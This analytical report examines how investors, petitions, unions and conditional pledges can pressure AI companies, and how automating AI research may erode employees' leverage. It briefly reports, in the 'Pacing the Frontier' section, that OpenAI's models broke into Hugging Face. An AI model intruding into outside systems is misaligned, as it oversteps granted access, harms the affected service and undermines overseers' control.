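OpenAI lost a major source of money early on when Musk stopped donating after the dispute over control. He had promised far more than the $38 million he gave. In 2019 OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI had other reasons to seek more capital, but losing Musk's support clearly did not make it less commercial. When a company can find a richer backer, a donor who leaves may only give more influence to someone who cares less about the original mission.

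Later investors showed how much influence conditional funding can have. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed it in October. An investor could in principle attach a safety test to funding in the same way, but the restructuring condition served to make OpenAI more attractive to investors.

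Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of Skype, has openly worried about extinction. He led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021 and signed a public call in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That year, Semafor reported that he thought his attempt to steer AI through investment had failed. He used voice without exit, objecting to the race while holding shares in one of the companies competing in it.

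Shareholders in listed companies can also put proposals to a vote. In December 2023 about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on AI-generated misinformation. Two months later 37.5% of votes at Apple, including those of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI. Neither request would have obliged the company to delay a model. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, so other shareholders cannot pass a proposal that both men oppose.

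None of these cases involves a large investor selling its stake in a frontier AI company, suing it or voting against its leaders because the models seemed too dangerous. Some investors may have declined to invest for that reason without announcing it, but there is little public evidence of investors defecting over safety, as the theory would predict while returns are high. An investor with $100 million in a company who expects 30% a year there and 8% elsewhere gives up an expected $22 million a year by selling. Another investor buys the shares, and the company still trains the same model. Unlike a researcher, a fund manager usually invests other people's money and may have a legal duty to seek a good return for them.

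A downturn could change this, as it does in autocracies. If AI shares fell sharply, more investors would probably raise safety concerns, because they would have a reason to complain and other people would be more willing to listen. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether these investors were worried about the models or about their losses.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the company had created five classes of shares and offered only one to the public. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described a plan to give the founders extra votes, partly to protect them from outside shareholders.

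In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) describes how votes in the company are divided. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Ordinary shares, including those the public bought, carry the other 49.9%. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal to slow down training even if every ordinary shareholder voted for it. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold shares with no general vote.

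Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission, elects the other four, though one of those seats needs additional approval. The trust's existing members choose new ones, so shareholders cannot replace the trustees either. This protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who want more caution and from those who want less, and the second group may well be larger. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the responsible development of AI, which might lead some investors to value its shares less.

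The trust therefore looks like a stronger check on the founders than the shareholders do. But most of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats when he returned, despite their legal authority. If the trust's directors tried to remove Amodei, they would need a successor whom employees and the main suppliers of computing power would accept.

Investors would also have trouble suing Anthropic for hiding the danger. Its filing devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's listed risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A shareholder would have a better case if the company concealed a particular incident or broke a specific promise.

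The flotation also left Anthropic less dependent on its investors, at least for a while. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September. Shareholders who sell now cannot take that money back. But Anthropic's commitments over a longer period come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it may need to raise much more if its revenue grows too slowly.

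Anthropic's suppliers are in a better position to withhold money. Google still had to provide up to $10 billion under an earlier financing agreement, subject to conditions, and AMD up to $2.5 billion as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. Zinner points out that having the right to withhold money does not show that a supplier has used it to pressure Anthropic. These suppliers resemble South Africa's lenders more than ordinary shareholders do, but they also sell Anthropic chips and computing power, so they would lose business if it trained fewer models.

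## Petitions, unions and pledges by staff who stay

Most people who object to what their AI company is doing keep their jobs and press its leaders as a group, a collective form of what Hirschman called voice. The pressure they exert depends on what they demand, how many sign, what they risk by signing, and what they threaten to do if the leaders refuse. A mild demand attracts more signatures but is easier for leaders to satisfy. Fewer people sign when signing is dangerous, but each signature is then stronger evidence of conviction.

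The threat matters most when the leaders have already heard the arguments. Let *C* be what giving way would cost the company, *L* the loss that staff could cause by carrying out their threat, and *t* the chance, as the executives see it, that they would do so. On purely financial grounds, the executives should give way if

*tL* > *C*

Even if a petition contains no threat, *t* may be above zero, because the signatures show who might resign or strike later. If *t* is zero, the signers have to rely on persuasion or embarrassment.

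### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb relied on persuasion. In the Franck Report, completed in June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before deciding whether to use it on Japan. They expected a surprise attack to set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of the weapon. Franck took the report to Washington but could not get a meeting with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it with an aide. A few days later four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

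Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then organised a petition to President Truman. In the final version, dated 17 July, seventy scientists in Chicago asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition back until 1 August, a week after the air force had received its orders to drop the bomb, and Truman probably never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

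The signers could not have stopped the bomb by refusing to work, because their laboratory had largely finished its main task of working out how to produce plutonium, and other sites were assembling the weapons. Secrecy kept them from taking their case to Congress or the newspapers, so they had no outside ally, and they could reach the president only through the general they disagreed with. They may not have spoken for most of their colleagues. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, and some of them may have meant an attack on a city.

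One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, had already quit Los Alamos in December 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He had joined the project because of the German effort. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them. The project tested its first bomb seven months after he left.

After the war the scientists could speak freely, and they had more success. They lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy. With Senator Brien McMahon as an ally, they helped win a 1946 law that put a civilian commission in charge. But they did not get international control, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

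### Project Maven

In 2018, Google's staff won a concession over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and that autumn it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

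AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* credits the employees with making Google abandon Maven. The timing supports this, and the contract was cheap to give up. Press reports put its initial value at $15 million or less. If executives feared that one signer in forty would leave, and that replacing each would cost $500,000, then rejecting the employees' demand would have cost Google about $50 million. But leaked emails showed that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, so money alone does not fully explain the decision. They may also have cared about Google's reputation among potential recruits.

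The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon still got its system because Palantir, which makes software for armies and intelligence agencies, took over the contract. Lovely notes that Maven later became the system through which the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI in classified settings.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 Anthropic was supplying its models to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for "all lawful use". It gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February to agree and threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which could make it lose customers as well as the contract. According to Lovely, the government had previously used that label only for companies tied to countries it considered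 adversaries.

The word "lawful" did not reassure people worried about surveillance. In an internal memo that Lovely quotes, Dario Amodei explained that the government could legally buy private data about citizens and use AI to build profiles of them. He added that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's existing terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out its threat. The company sued in March, and a federal judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

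In this dispute, the leaders of one company were resisting the government, and staff at its competitors tried to get their own leaders to do the same. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, since each would be more likely to give in if it expected the others to. They hoped to prevent this by showing where staff at both companies stood.

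OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline and said it protected the same red lines as Anthropic's, but some outside analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. In late April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. News that Google had signed came almost immediately afterwards. Its agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose" and required Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asked. The text stated that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

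Google had roughly twice as many employees in 2026 as in 2018, yet far fewer signed. Protest had become riskier, because in 2024 the company fired 50 people who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Some staff may also have concluded that letters no longer worked. But ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) describes a petition that union leaders delivered to Pichai in July, with about seven times as many signatures as the letter on classified work. People may feel more strongly about their jobs than about military contracts, but unions across the country also collected names for that petition.

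Giving in to staff would also have hurt Google far more than it did in 2018. Google lost one contract by dropping Maven, but refusing the Pentagon in April 2026 could have brought the treatment Anthropic had just received, at a time when Google was also fighting antitrust cases. The government had raised *C* in the inequality, so staff would have needed a much stronger threat to get the same result.

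If Google had refused, the Pentagon would have had other suppliers. Lovely lists OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection among the companies that accepted similar terms. A joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might have been much harder to work around, but SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, would probably have supplied a frontier model.

### Alex Turner's campaign

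Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has given the fullest inside account of one of these campaigns. He left out what people told him privately, so outsiders can't check his version of some events. He is also openly disappointed with several of the people he describes.

Turner began in January 2026 by trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration authorities, after federal agents had shot people dead. Google had already ignored a large petition about this. He thought the company would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but might care about ten people who were hard to replace. He then decided that one such person, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, might be enough. Dean helped lead the development of Gemini and had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. In 2018 he had signed a pledge not to take part in or support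 the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

When the Pentagon confronted Anthropic, Turner shifted his campaign to military AI. He posted a message in an internal discussion channel, noted which of the more than 125 people had reacted to it with a heart, and contacted them privately. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed the red lines. Turner also persuaded several senior employees to signal that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

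In March Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of those signatures and partly because Google had dropped Maven after the 2018 protests. This is the best evidence that the campaign had an effect. A customer who fears a staff revolt may look for another supplier, so employees can put a contract at risk without persuading their own executives. The doubts did not last, and Google signed with the Pentagon a few weeks later.

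Turner also knew that a refusal would need a workable alternative. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that would have required human control over each use of force and banned using bulk data to profile people not already under investigation. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, and staff would have learned each year when executives had overruled it. He suggested over lunch that Dean could lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Demis Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months.

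Outside support did not come either. At a conference in Paris, Turner asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to back Anthropic. Its leaders announced from the stage that they would poll members but, according to Turner, never did, and the association made no statement.

Turner resigned after the deal and knew of only one other person who left over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. So neither the ten nor the hundred tested their threat. Turner infers from the lack of binding concessions in the contract that Dean did not threaten to resign. But Dean might have made the threat and been refused, or decided that he could do more good by staying.

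Turner preferred to rely on one person because a group is easier to break. Pichai could offer some members of a group $15 million each to stay, and the others would lose heart. Suppose ten people agree to resign unless the company refuses a contract, and each has a 90% chance of holding out. If the threat needs all ten, it has a 35% chance of surviving, compared with 90% for a threat that depends on one person. If it needs only eight of them, the chance rises to 93%. These figures assume that people decide independently, and in practice one defection from the group would probably encourage others. The calculation is still a reason to recruit more people than the threat requires.

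Internal ethics reviews may limit Google's military work more effectively than petitions. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Reviewers can reject a project when they know what it is for, but under a contract that allows all lawful uses, the government doesn't have to tell them.

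### The union at DeepMind

Neither the petition to Dean nor the letter to Pichai created a lasting organisation. DeepMind employees in London tried to create one by joining the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and in early May 2026 the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google for recognition. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek it, but does not give the number of voters. A DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". This was also correct, because the roughly 1,000 staff in London had not voted as a whole.

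The organisers wanted Google to restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. If it did not, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly but keep making minor updates so that managers would not notice.

A hidden slowdown protects the people taking part, but it is a poor threat because executives who cannot distinguish it from an unlucky month have no reason to concede anything. Strikers who announce it lose the protection of secrecy. They may also lack legal protection, since British law generally protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has held a ballot and given notice. Nobody had publicly reported a research strike by early December, although a successful hidden one would leave little evidence.

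On 19 May Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered to meet the unions through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened 20 working days of talks, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body, to impose recognition, and a law that took effect in April had made this easier. New rules also gave unions a right to enter workplaces. In November, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices.

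The vote had not yet taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of eligible staff at 1,200. Steinhorn interviewed two anonymous supporters of the union and Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over DeepMind's military contracts. None of them was neutral, and all three thought DeepMind would find its researchers hard to replace. Liguori said that AI companies could not afford strikes, but that she was not claiming one was close.

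Winning the vote might not give the organisers what they want. DeepMind argues that a union could bargain over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law largely supports this position, because recognition imposed by the arbitration committee covers only those subjects unless the two sides agree on more. A recognised union would still have members, money and the ability to call a lawful strike over pay or hours. It could offer to settle such a dispute in return for an ethics clause, though this would be a slow way to influence a military contract.

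The clearest concession so far has been on a different issue, the right to criticize the company. Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts. OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements in 2024 after similar publicity. Both concessions give critics more freedom to speak but don't require the companies to change what they build.

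A union of AI researchers in the United States would face further obstacles. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but generally not over business strategy. The law also excludes supervisors, who could include many team leaders. Under a 1938 Supreme Court decision, a company may permanently replace workers who strike for economic reasons, so employees who are easy to replace take a serious risk by striking. Those who are hard to replace are safer, but many may count as supervisors.

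### Pacing the Frontier

The military campaigns tried to change what individual companies would sell. On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of competing companies made a demand about the AI race as a whole. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It argued that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

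The workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause later, not to pause now. The tools for doing so would include ways to check whether a competitor had really slowed down.

The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the next day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the project, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

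Mowshowitz reproduces a breakdown by Andrew Trask, who counted the names and took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 10% | 546 | About 5,600 |
| OpenAI | About 3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2% | 199 | About 10,200 |

The figures are rough, but Anthropic's share was clearly the highest. Its staff may have been the most worried, and they risked the least, since their chief executive had signed the same text. A signature from Google or Meta is therefore more informative than one from Anthropic, by Lohmann's reasoning about the Leipzig crowds. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Many may never have been asked or may work far from research, so their missing signatures are weak evidence of disagreement.

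Employees who sign a petition that their leader has also signed are hardly defecting from that leader, so Anthropic staff who signed alongside Amodei were not withdrawing support from him. Employees of Google and Meta who signed came a little closer to defection, because their companies, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, had not endorsed the text.

The signers all kept working, so they did not defect from the race either. They asked an outside authority for help so that their companies could slow down later without losing to one another. Similarly, a manufacturer that would like to install expensive pollution filters might ask for a law that makes its competitors install them too. Such a request can be sincere, but it can also be comfortable for an executive, who gets credit for caution while somebody else has to act first. The text alone cannot show whether the request is sincere. It would be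 better evidence if a company supported a specific law or accepted inspections before its rivals did.

For ordinary employees, the statement was still a form of voice, directed at the government as well as their employers. They could also quote it later if their company opposed the measures its leaders had asked for.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Before July, an executive at one company might have favoured a joint slowdown but assumed that competitors would dismiss the idea. Afterwards, each executive could see that senior people at the other companies had endorsed at least preparing for one, and knew that the others could see this too.

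How much this helps depends on what a company gains by racing while its competitor slows down. In this invented example, both would prefer a joint slowdown:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | Both get 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | Both get 2 |

If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should slow down if *p* is above two thirds. Common knowledge could be enough to make A slow down, because it can raise *p* past that point. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, A does better by racing whatever B does, and learning B's opinions doesn't change A's choice. The companies would then need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than 1 for it, to make racing alone worth less than the 4 each gets from a joint slowdown. The signers' request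 for technical and governance tools makes most sense if they think they are in this second situation.

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless development stops. He thought the statement was progress but too soft. He objected to phrases such as "may need" and "emerging risks", which a politician could read as meaning hacking when a signer meant human extinction. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed on the substance but argued that the word "stop" would have driven away many signers, and that the ambiguity was deliberate.

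Both describe the trade-off between a strong demand and a long list of names. The organisers got competing chief scientists to agree in public, but their demand left the government free to respond with a research programme or a committee. It was so broad that people who disagreed about whether AI should ever slow down could all sign it. The list therefore shows agreement that the tools should exist, but gives little indication of who would use them, or when.

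### Conditional pledges

A researcher may want to go beyond a petition and stop working, but one person's strike achieves nothing. Under a proposal published in May 2026, researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at the leading companies made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, without naming the companies. The proposal was partly inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt their own research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

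Suppose that 60 out of 100 researchers would each stop work if at least 50 others did. Nobody is willing to go first, so without a pledge all 100 keep working, and an outsider would see no sign that most of them wanted to stop. If they can sign a pledge that takes effect only once 51 people have signed, all 60 can sign it and stop on the same day. A pledge can produce action where a cascade would never begin, because it doesn't need anyone who is willing to stop first.

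In the imagined strike at OpenAI in 2023, a person who strikes with too few others gets a payoff of 0. The pledge removes that risk, because everyone keeps working unless enough people sign.

| Choice | If enough people take part | If too few take part |
|---|---|---|
| Stop work without a pledge | 5 | 0 |
| Sign a conditional pledge | 5 | 6 |
| Sign nothing and keep working | 4 | 6 |

As before, someone without a pledge should stop work only if the chance of enough people joining is above 86%. Between the second and third rows, signing is at least as good in both columns and better if the strike goes ahead, so even a 5% chance of success justifies signing.

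The pledge removes the fear of acting alone, but it works only for people who would rather join a successful strike than let others strike for them. If keeping a salary while others made the sacrifice were worth 5.5 instead of 4, not signing would be the better choice.

Signing may itself harm people, by an amount *e*, if their employer can find out who has signed. In the table, the pledge is then worth signing only if the chance of success is greater than *e*. If *e* is 0.3, people need to think the strike has more than a 30% chance of success, and early signers have little reason to think so. Confidentiality is therefore essential, but the organisers also have to check that each signer works at an AI company. The proposal's author doubted that anyone could verify a work email address without some risk of exposure. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, contacts a lawyer only when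 several people have reported the same person. Encryption like Callisto's could partly solve the problem by keeping names sealed until enough researchers had pledged.

No system can verify that people will keep their promise. People risk little by signing a pledge that seems unlikely to take effect, so some signers would never have seriously considered stopping, and executives would guess this. Once the number of signatures approached the trigger, executives could also offer bonuses to a few signers, as Turner expected Pichai to do.

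Staff who kept their pledge could lose their jobs and unvested shares, and those on work visas might also have to leave the country. The visa risk affects a large part of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo found that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States first studied in another country, though some have since become permanent residents or citizens. Funders could cover lost salaries more easily than they could replace a visa sponsor.

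Staff at some companies may not join. The proposal's list of frontier companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as American companies, but Chinese researchers might attract their government's attention by taking part. Leaving them out would make the pledge easier to organise but would give American researchers a reason to refuse. If a company outside the agreement is three months behind, a six-month strike lets it take the lead. A shorter strike would avoid this but leave little extra time for safety research, so its main effect would be to show governments how worried the researchers were.

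A later variant would have employees sign a contract to resign if their company crossed agreed red lines, with a third party telling the employer only how many had signed. These lines are difficult to choose. Few people would give up millions of dollars over a minor breach, and a breach serious enough to make them do it might come too late for their resignations to matter. The company could also follow the exact wording of each rule while evading its purpose.

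Nobody appears to have launched either kind of pledge by early December 2026. The person who made the May proposal could not lead the project and asked others to take it over, beginning with a survey of researchers about the conditions under which they would stop. That survey would be useful even if no strike followed, because nobody knows how many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would give up anything to slow down. It may need to happen soon, since the automation the signatories warned about would also make them easier to replace.

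## How automated AI research changes employees' leverage

A ruler who needs fewer people's cooperation has less to fear from defection. AI companies still depend on skilled researchers, but they are building AI systems to do those researchers' work. If they succeed, a walkout may barely delay a project that it would halt today.

Bahrain's monarchy survived an uprising in 2011 partly because it needed little from the people who opposed it. Most Bahrainis were Shia Muslims, but the ruling family was Sunni and had staffed its security forces mainly with Sunnis, many of them recruits from countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Syria. Few of these men had relatives in the crowds that filled the capital that February. In March about 1,500 soldiers and police arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the government cleared the streets. Trade unions called a general strike, but most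 of the state's revenue came from oil, which needed few workers. The government and employers dismissed thousands of people and kept operating. It also helped the monarchy that many Sunni Bahrainis feared what would replace it.

### Selectorate theory

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) relates a leader's security to the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy *S* is the electorate, while in a one-party state it may be the party members with enough rank to install or remove a leader.

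The cheapest way for a leader to buy support depends on *W*, the number of supporters the leader needs. In one example, a leader has $1,000, which could either pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country or be split among the supporters as cash. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each would get $100, so they prefer cash. If the leader needs 100, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good. Supporters prefer cash whenever *W* is below 50, because each then gets more than $20.

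The size of the selectorate, *S*, affects supporters' loyalty to a leader. People who help a challenger win cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition, because the challenger can then choose from the whole selectorate. Their chance of a place is *W*/*S*, where *W* is the size of the coalition. With a coalition of 10, the chance is 10% if the selectorate has 100 members and 1% if it has 1,000. The lower the chance, the less a leader has to give supporters to keep them.

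The theory suggests that as AI companies automate research, they will use bonuses instead of principles to keep employees loyal. A company that needs 1,000 researchers may find it cheapest to adopt a policy that most of them value, such as refusing weapons work, because the policy costs the same however many people it pleases. If automation reduces the number it needs to ten, the company can take the weapons contract and make all ten rich.

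The part about loyalty fits AI companies less well, because researchers can get a written offer from a rival before they resign. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful *W* and *S* are even for dictatorships, which may have no formal rules for changing leaders and where both numbers are hard to measure. Employees of AI companies have no formal vote on their chief executive either, although OpenAI's staff in effect decided who held the job in 2023.

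Gehlbach's model of exit and voice avoids this problem because it needs only *m*, what members get elsewhere, and *r*, what the leaders keep if the members leave. Automation raises *r*. Once rivals automate too, they hire fewer people, which lowers *m*. If *m* fell from 0.6 to 0.2 while *r* rose from 0.2 to 0.6, staff would still gain 0.1 by organising. They would be as willing to organise as before but would end up with far less. A wave of union drives would therefore be poor evidence that employees were gaining power.

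### A walkout at a partly automated company

A simple formula can illustrate how much a walkout would cost. Let *H* be human research labour, *C* machine labour and *a* the weight of human labour, a number between 0 and 1. Research output is then

*H*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

If half the staff leave and the machines keep working, output falls to 0.5^*a* of its old level. The values of *a* below are invented.

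| Weight of human labour (*a*) | Output lost if half the staff leave | Output lost if nine in ten leave | Extra machine labour needed to make up for losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 34% | 75% | 183% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% | 8% |

If half the staff left, a year's research would take about 18 months with *a* at 0.6 and about 13 months with *a* at 0.1. In the second case, the company could avoid the delay by using 8% more machine labour.

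The difference can decide whether executives concede. Suppose they see a 50% chance that half the staff will walk out, and meeting the staff's demand would be as bad as losing 10% of a year's research. When *a* is 0.6, the expected loss from refusing is 17% of a year's research, so they should concede. When *a* is 0.1, the expected loss is about 3%, so they should refuse.

The formula treats all researchers as equally useful, though one who knows why a training run keeps failing may matter more than fifty others. It also assumes that the machines work as well without the people who direct and repair them. It leaves out new recruits, damage to the company's reputation and harm from undetected mistakes.

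Its most doubtful assumption is that more machine labour can always make up for less human labour. If every experiment needed an hour of human judgement that no machine could supply, losing half the staff would halve the output, even if AI did 99% of the work. Kwa, a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, raises this possibility about coding. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half deciding what to write and checking it. If each piece of code still needs as much deciding and checking, even instant coding can only double the engineer's output.

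### How much research AI does now

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (Mentat, *The lab that wants a brake*). The company said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. We can't infer *a* from it either, because writing code is only part of research.

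The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

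Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

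If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, so if training runs grow no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving methods that quickly takes about four to nine times the labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten because the easy ideas also run out sooner. Anthropic employees informally estimate about twelve.

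A tenfold speed-up can leave employees with a great deal of leverage or almost none, depending on whether the AI agents need people to direct them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress depends on labour, both human and AI, raised to the power 0.55 and research compute raised to the power 0.45. If each researcher directs a group of agents that are useless without them, losing half the staff removes half the labour and slows progress by 32%. If the agents supply nine tenths of the labour and need no direction, the same departures remove only 5% of the labour and slow progress by about 3%.

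METR's report favours the first picture for now. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but that Anthropic researchers saw signs this might change soon. The people who do that work should therefore still have considerable leverage.

METR also tested the speed-up directly in a pilot experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Employees' leverage depends on how much a person adds to what the model can do alone, which the experiment didn't measure. Measuring it would require comparing people who use Fable 5 with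 Fable 5 working alone on the same task.

Tadepalli thinks AI explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, not for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, AI has replaced less human work than METR's figure suggests, but the people who supply the computing power matter more.

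Employees may not know how replaceable they are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's August report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Executives who see all the internal data can judge the damage from a walkout better than the staff threatening it.

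### Insiders as a check on power

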